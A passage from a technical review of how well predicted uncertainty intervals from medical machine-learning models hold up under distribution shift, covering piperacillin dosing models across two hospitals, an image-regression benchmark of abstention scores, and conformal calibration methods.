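| Stays the same | Stays the same | The narrow intervals are justified, but width does not flag rarity |
| Stays the same | Rises | Width flags rarity even though predictions remain accurate |

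The result could depend on whether the model fits the ten remaining patients poorly or memorises them, as with the isolated points in Stirn and colleagues' simulation. The researcher should therefore repeat the experiment with different loss functions and stopping times before generalising.

The opposite experiment would make the difficult group as common as the others. Adding patients with weak hearts is hard, but a researcher can remove patients with normal hearts until every band of ejection fraction has the same number of training videos. If noise in the volume measurements explains the wide intervals, σ should still be about 1.75 times as large at an ejection fraction of 30% as at 60%, as the formula predicts. If rarity explains part of the difference, the ratio should be lower than in the original network.

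A quicker check, which needs no retraining, is to look at interval widths for patients with very high ejection fractions. These patients are also rare, but the formula predicts half as much measurement noise at 80% as at 60%. Their intervals should be narrow if σ mainly reflects that noise and wide if it mainly reflects rarity. The overall correlation of −0.39 doesn't show which is true, because the many patients with low and normal ejection fractions could produce it whatever the widths at the top of the range.

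## Piperacillin levels in a second hospital: a change the interval did not register

The studies of surgery times, ultrasound and electrocardiograms tested each model on patients from the same population as its training data. Verhaeghe, Dhaese and colleagues (2022), in *Development and evaluation of uncertainty quantifying machine learning models*, also tested theirs in a second hospital, where most patients received a lower dose of piperacillin. The predicted drug levels there were far too high, and the intervals hardly widened.

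Piperacillin is an antibiotic for serious infections. Its concentration in the blood is hard to predict in critically ill patients, and laboratory results often arrive late. Verhaeghe and colleagues therefore predicted it from data that intensive care units already collect, such as kidney function and blood counts. They treated concentrations below 91 mg/L as possibly too low, assuming a bacterium that is hard to kill, and those of 160 mg/L or more as potentially toxic. With an interval, a doctor can judge how likely a patient's concentration is to be in range. For one patient, whose measured concentration was 130 mg/L, the model predicted 124 mg/L with a standard deviation of 27, so the predicted chance of being in range was roughly three in four.

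### Two dosing schemes

The training hospital, in Ghent, supplied 752 measurements from 282 patients, and Verhaeghe and colleagues trained on 240 of them and tested on the other 42. The second hospital, in Groningen, supplied 46 measurements from 15 patients. Both hospitals gave a first dose of 4 g and then a continuous infusion, whose rate depended on creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. The table shows the daily dose after the first 24 hours.

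| Creatinine clearance (mL/min) | Ghent | Groningen |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 | 8 g | 8 g |
| 15–19 | 12 g | 8 g |
| 20–29 | 12 g | 12 g |
| 30–39 | 16 g | 12 g |
| 40 or more | 16 g | 12 g |

About three-quarters of the Groningen measurements belong in the last row. The median concentration was 50 mg/L in Groningen and 81 mg/L in Ghent. The Groningen data came from *Target attainment with continuous dosing of piperacillin/tazobactam in critical illness* (2017), in which Aardema, Nannan Panday and colleagues had already judged the dosing too low for their main target. Only 5 of their 18 patients reached 80 mg/L within an hour and stayed above it.

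### From two quantiles to a standard deviation

The main model has three sets of boosted trees, which predict by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. One set predicts the median concentration, and the other two use quantile regression to predict the 10th and 90th percentiles. A second version, for patients with an earlier measurement, takes that measurement as an input and predicts the 9th and 91st percentiles.

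Verhaeghe and colleagues call this a quantile ensemble, and they convert its output into a normal distribution. If the upper quantile lies z standard deviations above the centre, the lower one lies z below it:

q_high = μ + zσ

q_low = μ − zσ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

σ = (q_high − q_low) / (2z)

The paper's formula divides the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles by z, which is 1.282, when it should divide by 2z, so it doubles σ. Dividing by z would be correct for the distance from the median to one of the two percentiles. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because the reported standard deviations are about the right size for the errors in Ghent.

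Suppose the three predictions for a patient are 60, 85 and 124 mg/L. The outer two are 64 apart, so σ is 64/2.563, or 25.0, and the 90% interval is 85 ± 41, or 44 to 126. The outer predictions were 25 below the median and 39 above it. The conversion discards this asymmetry, although allowing for it is one of the advantages of quantile regression.

### The calibration error

To measure calibration, Verhaeghe and colleagues propose the absolute distribution coverage error (ADCE). Let C(p) be the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals with a stated coverage of p. They compute C(p) for p between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.001 and take

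ADCE = 2 × average of |C(p) − p|

The score is 0 if every stated coverage is right and 1 if the intervals never contain the outcome, because the average gap between stated and observed coverage is then one half. An ADCE of 0.62 therefore means an average gap of 31 percentage points. A signed version, the DCE, omits the absolute value, so it is positive when intervals are too wide and negative when they are too narrow.

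Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ADCE of about 0.63/√n when tested on n independent outcomes. This is 0.05 for the 151 test measurements in Ghent and 0.09 for the 46 in Groningen.

### What happened in Groningen

Verhaeghe and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process with constant noise. The table gives the results for both models, with errors and standard deviations in mg/L and the Ghent value first in each cell.

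| Model | Earlier measurement | Mean absolute error | Mean predicted σ | ADCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | No | 21.6 → 38.7 | 23.5 → 25.5 | 0.06 → 0.62 |
| Boosted trees | Yes | 18.2 → 21.1 | 18.0 → 17.6 | 0.07 → 0.31 |
| Gaussian process | No | 23.5 → 55.3 | 41.2 → 42.8 | 0.29 → 0.39 |
| Gaussian process | Yes | 19.4 → 22.7 | 28.9 → 28.2 | 0.28 → 0.15 |

For patients without an earlier measurement, the boosted trees' average error rose by 79% in Groningen and their average σ by 9%. Calibration went from about as good as the test could show to very poor. According to the paper's text, the intervals were too narrow, which fits the size of the errors. The printed DCE of +0.62 would instead mean that they were far too wide.

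Most of the error was overprediction. Predictions were 30.7 mg/L too high on average, and the median overprediction was 68%. A Groningen patient with a true concentration of 60 mg/L might therefore get a prediction of about 101. With σ = 25.5, the model would estimate only a 36% chance of a level below 91, so a doctor might not raise the dose even though the patient needs more.

The version that used an earlier measurement had smaller errors, presumably because a low earlier concentration reflects the lower dose. Its predictions were still 15.0 mg/L too high on average, and its intervals were slightly narrower than in Ghent.

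The Gaussian process gave nearly every patient an interval of the same width. In the version with an earlier measurement, σ averaged 28.9 in Ghent, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 between patients. These intervals were too wide in Ghent. In Groningen the extra width offset part of the bias, so calibration improved from 0.28 to 0.15, even though σ had not grown and the median prediction was 25% too high. A hospital that checked only coverage could wrongly conclude that the model had adapted to the new setting.

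### Why the model missed the change

Dose was a candidate input, but it is missing from the table of inputs for the final models. A passage about an individual patient does mention dose as an input whose influence was too small to plot. Either way, the predictions hardly depended on it.

In Ghent, the dose added no information once a model had the creatinine clearance. The hospital had one dosing scheme, in which clearance determined the dose, and everyone with a clearance of 30 or more got 16 g a day. The trees learned what concentration follows from a given clearance under that scheme, and they made the same prediction for a Groningen patient with the same record. The difference in dosing was therefore a hidden shift, and neither the predicted concentration nor σ could reflect it.

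The lower dose may not account for the whole error. Part of piperacillin's elimination saturates, so concentrations rise faster than the dose. A dose of 16 g a day is 33% higher than 12 g, but with the typical values from the pharmacokinetic model that Verhaeghe and colleagues used for comparison, a 70 kg patient with a clearance of 100 mL/min would reach about 51 mg/L on 16 g and 36 mg/L on 12 g, a difference of 42%. The median overprediction was 68%. The Groningen patients also had more organ failure, and Groningen measured creatinine clearance from 24 hours of urine, while Ghent used 8 hours. With 15 patients, chance may account for some of the rest.

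The pharmacokinetic model provides better evidence that dose was the main cause. It calculates concentrations from the dose and the estimated rate of elimination. Without an earlier measurement, its median prediction was 38% too low in Ghent and 34% too low in Groningen. The bias was similar in both places, as one would expect if dose explained most of the difference.

### The right spread around the wrong centre

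Verhaeghe and colleagues then subtracted the mean error from every Groningen prediction. This lowered the boosted trees' ADCE from 0.62 to 0.13 without an earlier measurement and from 0.31 to 0.15 with one. The DCE became slightly positive in both cases, so the intervals were a little too wide on average. The predicted spread had been roughly right, but the predictions themselves were biased.

Verhaeghe and colleagues estimated the correction from the same 46 measurements (31 for the second version) on which they evaluated it, so their claim that the result proves the quantile ensemble generalises is too strong. After the correction, the mean error is zero by construction. The right correction for a new group of Groningen patients could be quite different. If errors for the same patient tend to be similar, the effective sample size is closer to 15 than to 46, and a 95% confidence interval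 for the mean error before correction runs from about 15 to 47 mg/L. Verhaeghe and colleagues themselves say that the corrected models need validation on new data.

With so few patients, the corrected scores are also compatible with anything from perfect calibration to moderate miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model tested on 15 independent patients would have an expected ADCE of 0.16. Because the score averages over all coverage levels, it can look good even when the intervals fail at the 90% or 95% level. For the version with an earlier measurement, the root mean squared error after correction was 23.8 mg/L, higher than the roughly 19.4 mg/L implied by the predicted standard deviations. A few very large errors would explain how intervals can look slightly too wide overall but be too narrow for some patients.

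The paper's assessment of the intervals in Ghent is also too favourable. It calls the trees' individual uncertainty predictions clinically useful and says the Gaussian process's have no real clinical value, because every patient gets the same one. The boosted trees had narrower and better-calibrated intervals. But the paper doesn't report whether patients with a larger σ had larger errors, and a low ADCE doesn't show that they did. The comparison also favours the trees, because Verhaeghe and colleagues chose the trees' settings to minimise the ADCE, while a single multiplier could have corrected much of the excess width of the Gaussian process's intervals.

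### Whether another score could have caught it

A better estimate of model uncertainty would not have helped. The members of an ensemble trained in Ghent should make similar predictions for a patient whose record resembles those of many Ghent patients, and a density score computed from the same record would indicate that the patient is familiar.

Groningen's patients had a median platelet count of 160, compared with 281 in Ghent, and their samples were taken earlier in treatment, at a median of 30 hours instead of 63. The version of the boosted trees that included an earlier measurement used both variables, so a density score on its inputs might have flagged these patients, but only by coincidence. If Groningen had treated the same mix of patients as Ghent on a lower dose, the predicted concentrations would still have been wrong and the score would have stayed low. If it had treated sicker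 patients on Ghent's dose, the score might have raised a false alarm.

Adding the dose to the inputs makes the shift detectable in principle. In Ghent, only patients with a clearance between 15 and 29 received 12 g a day, so the training data contain no patient on 12 g with a clearance of 100. A density score could detect such a patient, and so could a simple rule that compares each prescription with Ghent's scheme.

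The predicted concentration could still be wrong, because Ghent's data can't show what a lower dose does to a patient with healthy kidneys. Patients on 12 g there had weak kidneys, which clear the drug slowly, so a model might even learn that the lower dose goes with higher concentrations. Maurel, Guilloux and colleagues (2026), in *Learning pharmacokinetic dynamics with structured neural ODEs for precision dosing*, simulated a related problem by giving the higher of two doses mainly to patients who eliminate the drug quickly. An existing neural model fitted the training doses about as well as before, but its predicted response to a dose change fell to about half the true one. For patients observed on 800 mg, it overpredicted exposure at 350 mg by a median of 88%. A model that added each dose to a separate drug state and kept the patient's physiology fixed overpredicted by 8%.

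A hospital can detect a shift of this kind quickly by comparing predictions with measured levels. After the mean correction, errors in Groningen had a standard deviation of about 31 mg/L, so the average error over ten patients with one measurement each has a standard error of about 10 mg/L. A bias of 31 mg/L would stand out in that sample. Each patient's interval would have stayed the same, but the hospital would have known not to trust the intervals.

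### Later models of drug levels

Most models of drug levels are never tested this way. *Analytical Models to Optimize Tacrolimus Dosing in Solid Organ Transplantation* reviewed 115 studies of tacrolimus, which prevents rejection of a transplanted organ, and only ten reported external validation. Later reviews can also leave out results from a second hospital. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications to Pharmacokinetic Modeling and Dose Prediction* gives the piperacillin models' errors only for Ghent and repeats the study's conclusion that the models are highly accurate.

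Several recent models do include the dose. Yu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism‐informed machine learning for individualized tacrolimus dose adjustment*, trained a network on 1,624 kidney transplant patients in Michigan. It doesn't predict the concentration directly. It estimates two numbers for each patient, α and k, and calculates the concentration at time t from all earlier doses Dᵢ, given at times tᵢ:

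C(t) = Σ α·Dᵢ·e^(−k(t − tᵢ))

For fixed α and k, cutting every dose by a quarter lowers the predicted concentration by exactly a quarter, even if the training data contain no such doses. But the network also receives the dose history when it estimates α and k, so it could still learn the Michigan doctors' dosing habits.

On patients from a Boston hospital, the mean squared error was 6.09 ng²/mL², lower than the 7.81 in Michigan, but R² also fell, from 0.537 to 0.397. Both could fall because concentrations varied less in Boston, which makes small errors easier to achieve. Yu and colleagues evaluated only point predictions, so their test doesn't show whether an interval would have stayed reliable. Ghanbari, Stevens and colleagues (2025) also evaluated only point predictions in *Nephrocast-V*, a network for the antibiotic vancomycin in which the dose was the most important continuous input.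 They tested it within one health system, where its average error of 3.15 mg/L was close to the 3.06 of pharmacists using dosing software.

A model that includes the dose may still not transfer. In *Population pharmacokinetics of piperacillin based on multicenter data*, a pharmacokinetic model for critically ill women had a median bias below 5.2% on an independent dataset when it made predictions before any concentration had been measured. But *Population pharmacokinetics of dalbavancin* tested published models of that antibiotic on patients in Nantes, and one had a median error of −54.6%.

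Maurel and colleagues provide some evidence on intervals from simulated tacrolimus patients, whose true exposure is known at every dose. Their best model for a change of dose had a median error of 10.0% at the current dose and 13.2% at another dose within the training range. At the new dose, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true exposure for only 46% of patients, and a second model's intervals did so for 32%. So an interval can fail badly even when the model receives the new dose and predicts its effect fairly well. They attribute the failure to overconfidence from training with a very small assumed noise. In a related experiment, a larger assumed noise raised coverage from 36% to 70% but did not improve accuracy. They give no coverage figure for the current dose, so the change of dose may not be the cause of the low coverage. Their tests on real patients, including 72 from an external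 cohort, measured point errors.

*Model-informed precision dosing of vancomycin in children* comes closer to testing predicted spread across hospitals. It compared the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of measured and simulated concentrations in data from three Australian children's hospitals, and found satisfactory agreement. This comparison checks the spread over the group as a whole, after adjusting for differences in the predicted concentrations. It can't show whether the model's predictions were worst for the patients with the widest intervals.

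The Ghent hospital has planned a larger test of its own models. The trial registration reproduced in Tundra Space's *Validation of Betalactam ML Prediction Models* describes daily comparisons of predicted and measured concentrations of piperacillin and a related antibiotic in 600 intensive care patients. The entry, last updated in June 2024, lists Ghent as the only site. Unless the hospital has changed its dosing scheme, the trial can test the intervals on many more patients, but not under the kind of change that made them fail in Groningen.

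## Eight image datasets under shift: predicted variance against other warning scores

The patients' records showed no sign of the lower dose in Groningen, so no score computed from those records could reliably have revealed it. A scan from another hospital often looks different from the training scans, and the predicted variance can respond to that difference. To test whether high variance is a good reason to withhold a prediction, Gustafsson and colleagues trained networks on images from one setting, applied them to images from another, and withheld the predictions with the highest variance. On the four medical datasets in their benchmark, this raised the coverage of the remaining intervals by less than two percentage points.

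### The datasets and the networks

In every dataset, the network estimates one number from an image. The table describes the four medical ones.

| Dataset | Outcome | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart ultrasound | Volume of the left ventricle | 7,460 from the end of contraction | 1,276 from just before contraction |
| Skin photographs | Number of lesion pixels | 6,592 from Austria | 2,259 from Australia |
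| Histology (stained tissue) | Number of pixels in cell nuclei | 10,808 from two collections | 2,267 from a third collection |
| Brain MRI | Number of tumour pixels | 20,614 slices | 6,252 slices from other scans |

The main change is in the outcomes for the heart dataset and in the images for the skin and histology datasets. The three histology collections come from different institutions, which preserved and stained the tissue differently. The brain dataset is close to a control because Gustafsson and colleagues split its 484 scans at random.

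Two more datasets use pictures taken from above. One task is to estimate a region's wealth, with different African countries in the training and test sets. The other is to measure the area of buildings, with training images from Austin and Chicago and test images from rural Austria.

The last two datasets are synthetic. One task is to count the cells in a microscope image, and the other is to estimate the angle of a chair. The basic versions have no shift, so Gustafsson and colleagues made two shifted versions of each by restricting the training outcomes. In the "tails" version of the cell task, the training images contain 51 to 150 cells and the test images contain 1 to 200. In the "gap" version, the training images contain fewer than 50 cells or more than 150.

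Every network was a ResNet34, a standard architecture that reduces an image to 512 numbers, called features, and computes the prediction from them. Gustafsson and colleagues compared five kinds of interval:

- a constant width around the prediction of a single network;
- a width based on disagreement among five networks that predict only the outcome;
- the interval of one Gaussian mean-variance network;
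- the combined interval of five such networks;
- quantile regression.

They then applied the additive conformal correction to all five, so that exactly 90% of intervals contained the outcome on validation images from the training setting.

### Coverage on the shifted images

| Test images | Constant width | Plain ensemble | Gaussian network | Gaussian ensemble | Quantile regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
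| Cells, no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells, tails | 55% | 50% | 54% | 59% | 52% |
| Brain MRI | 89% | 88% | 87% | 87% | 88% |
| Skin | 71% | 74% | 80% | 82% | 72% |
| Heart | 60% | 71% | 73% | 80% | 71% |
| Histology | 84% | 81% | 59% | 55% | 68% |

The small shortfall in coverage on brain scans may be due to chance. The test slices came from about a fifth of the 484 scans, and if the intervals for slices from the same scan tend to be right or wrong together, coverage has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

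The other shortfalls are too large for that explanation, and conformal calibration did not prevent them. Its guarantee requires the new images to be exchangeable with the validation images in both appearance and outcomes. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) illustrates the easily overlooked requirement on outcomes. Resampling familiar test images to change the mix of diagnoses broke the coverage guarantee, even though the images themselves were unchanged. The paper recommends collecting a new calibration set in each setting. That would restore average coverage, but a hospital would first need measured outcomes for some of its own patients.

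On the heart images, the Gaussian network's intervals covered 13 percentage points more of the outcomes than the constant-width intervals did. The two had similar average widths on validation images, 52 and 47 mL. The Gaussian network therefore probably widened its intervals for at least some of the larger hearts.

On histology the order reversed. The Gaussian intervals were wider than the constant ones on validation images (an average of 1,212 pixels versus 994) but covered far fewer outcomes at the new institution. Gustafsson and colleagues write that they don't know why variable-width intervals did badly there, but their experiments on withholding predictions suggest a possible reason.

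### Three reasons to withhold a prediction

In these experiments, a Gaussian network reports its interval only if a score κ(x) is below a threshold. Gustafsson and colleagues compared three scores:

- **Predicted variance:** κ(x) = σ²(x).
- **Feature-space density:** They fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the 512 features of the training images. The score is high when the mixture gives a new image's features a low density.
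- **Nearest neighbours:** The score is the average distance from the new image's features to those of the ten most similar training images.

The threshold for each score was its 95th percentile among validation images, so about 5% of test images should exceed it without a shift. Each cell in the last three columns gives the share of predictions withheld, followed by the coverage of the rest.

| Test images | Coverage, nothing withheld | Variance | Density | Nearest neighbours |
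|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | 54% | 31% → 69% | 46% → 89% | 43% → 86% |
| Cells, gap | 66% | 3% → 65% | 51% → 89% | 46% → 87% |
| Brain MRI | 87% | 2% → 88% | 3% → 88% | 5% → 89% |
| Skin | 80% | 22% → 80% | 15% → 82% | 7% → 81% |
| Heart | 73% | 31% → 75% | 29% → 75% | 9% → 74% |
| Histology | 59% | 0.1% → 59% | 9% → 60% | 15% → 61% |
| Buildings | 70% | 29% → 73% | 35% → 77% | 16% → 65% |

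Density restored coverage almost completely on the synthetic images but had little effect on the medical ones. Predicted variance did worse overall. The paper calls its effect on the synthetic datasets "marginal", which understates the rise in coverage from 54% to 69% in the tails version of the cell task.

The withheld shares can also be used to measure detection, although the study did not set out to do this. All the skin, heart and histology test images come from the shifted setting, so the share withheld is the share of shifted images that a score flags when its threshold flags 5% of familiar ones. By this measure, variance was the best of the three scores on skin and heart images. It flagged 31% of the heart images, about six times the expected 5%, while nearest neighbours flagged 9%.

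On the histology dataset, predicted variance flagged only about three of the 2,267 test images. If the predicted variances had stayed the same, about 113 would have exceeded the threshold. High variances had nearly disappeared at the new institution, which would explain why the Gaussian intervals there were too narrow. The network may have learned that noise grows with the number of nuclei and detected fewer nuclei in the new tissue. It would then have predicted lower variances, as the blood pressure model did for the 20-year-old. The paper doesn't report predicted variances by nucleus count, so this is a guess.

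The results on the synthetic datasets are consistent with this explanation. In the tails version of the cell task, a rising noise trend can continue beyond 150 cells and produce high variances. In the gap version, training images lie on both sides of the missing range, and the variance can pass smoothly from one side to the other. Variance flagged 31% of images in the tails version and 3% in the gap version.

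### Why density worked only on synthetic images

The published averages allow an estimate of how often the withheld intervals would have been correct. If p is the share of predictions that the network reports, then

coverage of all images = p × coverage of reported images + (1 − p) × coverage of withheld images

Solving for the last term gives the figures below. They are approximate, because each input is an average over five networks.

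| Test images | Score | Coverage, reported | Coverage, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells, tails | Density | 89% | 14% |
| Cells, tails | Variance | 69% | 22% |
| Skin | Density | 82% | 66% |
| Skin | Variance | 80% | 79% |
| Heart | Density | 75% | 68% |
| Heart | Variance | 75% | 69% |
| Buildings | Nearest neighbours | 65% | 95% |

On the cell images, the density score withheld intervals that were almost always wrong. On the heart images, the intervals it withheld were correct nearly as often as the ones it kept. On the building images, the nearest-neighbour score withheld mostly correct intervals, so coverage fell.

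Part of the contrast comes from how Gustafsson and colleagues built the datasets. If the test counts are spread evenly from 1 to 200, half the images in the tails version lie within the training range, where the intervals work. A score can then restore coverage by removing the other half, and the density score kept 54% of the images. In the tails version of the chair task, two-thirds of the angles lie within the training range, and the density score kept 66%. The skin and histology test sets contain no images from the training setting, so the images that remain after the strangest are withheld are still unfamiliar.

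Gustafsson and colleagues suggest another explanation, that real images need a better model of density. They tried mixtures of two and eight distributions, different numbers of neighbours, a different distance measure and spectral normalisation, but none clearly improved the results. A different network might have helped more, because one trained only to count nuclear pixels may discard differences in staining, and a density computed from its features can't recover them.

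But even a perfect density model might not have restored coverage. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain that the best possible score for separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones is

p_new(x) / p_train(x)

Here p_new and p_train are the densities of inputs in the new setting and in the training data. The formula doesn't include the outcome, the prediction or the error, so the ratio can be high for a photograph with an unusual colour tint even if the lesion is easy to outline, and low for a faint lesion that the network measures badly.

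The best score for minimising the average error of the predictions that remain is the expected error, while the best for finding avoidable error is the model's excess error over the best possible predictor. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on classification datasets with repeated human labels and found cases where a method ranked near the top for one of these tasks and near the bottom for another.

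### Coverage is a hard test for variance

Coverage after withholding depends on how often the remaining intervals miss the outcome, and a wide interval can contain the outcome even when the error is large. If σ is correct for every patient, every interval has a 10% chance of missing. Withholding the widest intervals then leaves coverage at 90%, even though it removes the patients with the largest errors.

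The same problem can arise with poorly calibrated intervals. The hypothetical Model B gave unfamiliar patients wider intervals, but its intervals covered only 59% of outcomes in both groups, so withholding every unfamiliar patient's interval would leave coverage at 59%. In the results table, Model B would look as useless as variance does on the skin images.

Something like this may have happened with the Gaussian ensemble on the heart images. Gustafsson and colleagues withheld the 31% of predictions on which its five networks disagreed most. Coverage fell from 80% to 76% on the remaining images, so about 87% of the withheld intervals must have contained the true value. Disagreement adds to the ensemble's variance, so the withheld intervals were probably wider than the rest. The withheld predictions may also have had larger errors, but the paper gives the ensemble's average error only for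 validation images. Comparing the average error before and after withholding would show whether the variance had ranked the images usefully.

Even if this objection holds, predicted variance failed to flag the new histology images at all, and the reported intervals still aren't safe. After filtering by variance removed 31% of the heart images, a quarter of the 90% intervals for the rest still missed the true volume.

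*Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* found a similar difference between ranking and scale on photographs of rooms. Its variance model underestimated the depth errors on mirrored versions of the photographs but had an AUROC of 0.79 in the same test of unfamiliar images. Simple image statistics would not have revealed the mirroring, because it leaves an image's colours and textures unchanged.

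### An alarm for a whole hospital

A hospital could instead count how often a score exceeds its threshold. Among 100 heart images from the shifted setting, about 31 would exceed the variance threshold, compared with the expected five. That would be a clear warning about the group, even though withholding those 31 predictions does little for the other 69 patients. An unusually low count can also be informative, because if 5% of images normally exceed the threshold, the chance that none of 100 independent images does is 0.6%.

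The number of images flagged is a poor guide to how much harm the shift has done. Density flagged 15% of the skin images and 9% of the histology images, but coverage was 80% on skin and only 59% on histology. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports the same difficulty with records from the COVID-19 period. Two standard tests detected a change in the inputs on every prediction task, but neither could tell the harmless shifts from the severe ones. Coverage in the new data ranged from 12% to 100%, against a target of 90%.

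### Limits of the benchmark

Gustafsson and colleagues repeated most of the experiments with 80% and 95% intervals and saw similar patterns, but results varied considerably between networks trained in the same way. On histology, the Gaussian network's coverage had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across five training runs, so the 59% figure is only a rough estimate.

All the results come from one architecture and 64 × 64 pixel images. The skin photographs were originally 450 × 600, and shrinking them may have removed details that would help a network measure a lesion or recognise a new camera. Larger images could make the predictions more accurate and the shift easier to detect, but the benchmark can't show whether the variance would become a better warning.

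Each image also has only one recorded outcome, so nobody knows how much of an error is noise. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yi and Bessa, 2025), a later version of the work on their three-network method, reuses the image datasets to evaluate the mean and the total uncertainty. To test whether the method separates noise from model uncertainty, it uses simulated materials and face photographs with several age estimates each.

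### Building density into the interval

Density can also be used to adjust an interval's width instead of to decide whether to report the interval. *Density-Regression* (2024) multiplies the natural parameters of the predicted distribution by the feature-space density, so the distribution becomes flatter as an image becomes less familiar. For a normal distribution, these parameters are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²), and multiplying both by a density d leaves the mean at μ and changes the variance to σ²/d. A density of 0.25 would double the standard deviation.

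The heart results set a limit on what this could achieve with the density scores that Gustafsson and colleagues used. Suppose the network gave an infinitely wide interval to each of the 29% of images that density flagged. All of those intervals would be correct, along with 75% of the others, so total coverage would be

0.29 + 0.71 × 0.75 = 0.82

The remaining misses are on images that density treats as familiar. Reaching 90% would require wider intervals for some of those too.

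### Reweighting the calibration patients

Weighted conformal calibration changes the calibration step instead of the network. Each calibration patient is weighted by the ratio p_new(x)/p_train(x), so patients who resemble those at the new hospital have more influence on the interval. To estimate this ratio, the hospital needs its own patients' images but not their outcomes.

The method also abstains automatically in some cases by returning an infinite interval. The new patient's own weight counts toward the total, and because that patient's error is unknown, the method treats it as infinite. With 199 calibration patients of weight 1 and a new patient of weight w, the new patient's share of the total is w/(199 + w). A 90% interval becomes infinite once this share exceeds 10%, which happens when w is above about 22. The hospital would get no usable interval for a type of patient more than about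 22 times as common there as in the training setting.

*Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests a version of this approach on the satellite images from which Gustafsson and colleagues took their wealth dataset. It held out nine countries and kept only test splits in which the old and new populations overlapped enough. The method's error exceeded the chosen limit in fewer than 5% of those splits, as intended. Methods that ignored the shift, or that controlled only the average error, exceeded the limit four to six times as often as intended.

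It matters whether the shifted data overlap the training data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared twelve methods on seven tabular engineering datasets, using random splits, a mild shift that still overlapped the training data, and a severe shift. In five datasets, the severe shift lay wholly outside the training range. For example, the test concrete was older than any training specimen.

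On random splits, the conformal methods' 95% intervals covered at least 94.6% of outcomes on every dataset. Under severe shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the eleven methods that always return an interval. The twelfth, weighted conformalised quantile regression, abstained on 85% of cases, and its coverage on the rest stayed close to 95%. Where the new cases lay wholly outside the training range, it abstained on 98% of them. The few intervals it returned for old concrete contained the outcome only 67% of the time.

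Lawal and colleagues found that the method abstained just as often when they supplied the exact weights, so using an estimated ratio did not cause the abstentions. They also note that the method can't detect a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs, such as the one in Groningen.

### What happened to width under severe shift

Lawal and colleagues also found that ensembles ranked their errors correctly but made their intervals too narrow, as Model B does. This supports using the width of ensemble intervals to rank cases, even where the intervals' stated coverage is wrong.

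Tree-based models, like those in the piperacillin study, gave intervals that stopped changing beyond the training range. A tree splits patients at values in its training data, so a model trained on ages 40 to 80 would put a 100-year-old in the same branch as an 80-year-old and assign both the same width. Gaussian processes sometimes reached full coverage, but with intervals twice as wide as the range of outcomes, which can serve as a warning but are too wide to be useful predictions.

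A developer can't reliably pick the best of these methods in advance. Settings that improved results on validation data from the training distribution also tended to improve them on random splits and under mild shift. Under severe shift, the correlation between improvement on the validation data and improvement on the shifted data was only 0.04. Choosing one component of the Gaussian process on the same validation data changed coverage by up to 47 percentage points in either direction.

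### Later medical images

Selective prediction also becomes less effective under shift in classification. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) tested this on artificially damaged photographs and on cancer detection in tissue images from a different hospital system. At every abstention rate, it compared each classifier's accuracy with the best that any ordering of the images could achieve. The gap widened as the shift grew, so the classifiers increasingly abstained on the wrong images.

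*Brain-PACE* (2026) gives interval coverage for two versions of a medical regression model of brain ageing from MRI. For both versions, coverage was closest to the stated level on the internal test set of healthy people and on participants in a Mayo Clinic study. In a Wisconsin study of people at risk of Alzheimer's disease, the 90% intervals covered 82.7% of outcomes for one version and 73.8% for the other. Coverage was lowest among people with mild cognitive impairment.

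The version with better coverage also had less spread-out predictions, so it did not gain its advantage by widening every interval. More accurate predictions are a more likely reason. Coverage in the engineering benchmark also fell most where prediction error had grown most, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

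## Hospital records with patient groups held out of training

Hospital records allow a more specific test than the previous benchmark, whose images came from settings that could differ from the training setting in many ways at once. A researcher removes one known group, such as patients with kidney failure, trains a model on everyone else, and checks whether the model's uncertainty is higher for the removed patients than for ordinary test patients.

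Most of this work predicts a risk or a class instead of a continuous outcome. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die, as do two earlier studies from the same company, Pacmed. *Inference for Deep Neural Network Estimators in Generalized Nonparametric Models* (Meng and Li, 2025) estimates the risk and number of readmissions, and *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) uses a classifier on COVID-19 records. Only *Combining Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties for Robust Healthcare Decision-Making* (Lin, Saarinen and Littman, 2020) predicts a continuous outcome with a variance, and it tests on artificially altered records instead of holding out a group.

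### What carries over from risks to predicted variance

A model that predicts death or survival has no separate variance to learn. If death counts as 1, survival as 0 and the risk of death is p, the noise variance is

p(1 − p)

A patient with a 2% risk has a noise standard deviation of 0.14, and one with a 13% risk has 0.34. Like this standard deviation, entropy, a common uncertainty score for classifiers, depends only on the risk p and is highest at p = 0.5. A single classifier that predicts a low risk therefore always has low entropy. A mean-variance network can pair a low prediction with a large σ because σ is a separate output, so entropy's failure to flag a group doesn't show that σ would fail too.

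Findings about disagreement between several models apply more readily across risks and continuous outcomes, since developers calculate it in much the same way for both. In both cases, as with the 20-year-old in the blood pressure example, the loss contains no term for patients missing from the training data.

### The groups that the scores missed

Ulmer and colleagues used 21,139 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital from the MIMIC-III database and 38,072 stays at hospitals across the United States from the eICU database. About 13% of the patients died. The models received 14 measurements from the first 48 hours, such as heart rate, blood glucose and blood pH, each summarised by 42 statistics.

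Ulmer and colleagues chose patient groups by sex, ethnicity, diagnosis and type of admission, with help from medical professionals. They also tested on newborns from MIMIC-III, whom their minimum age of 18 had already excluded from training.

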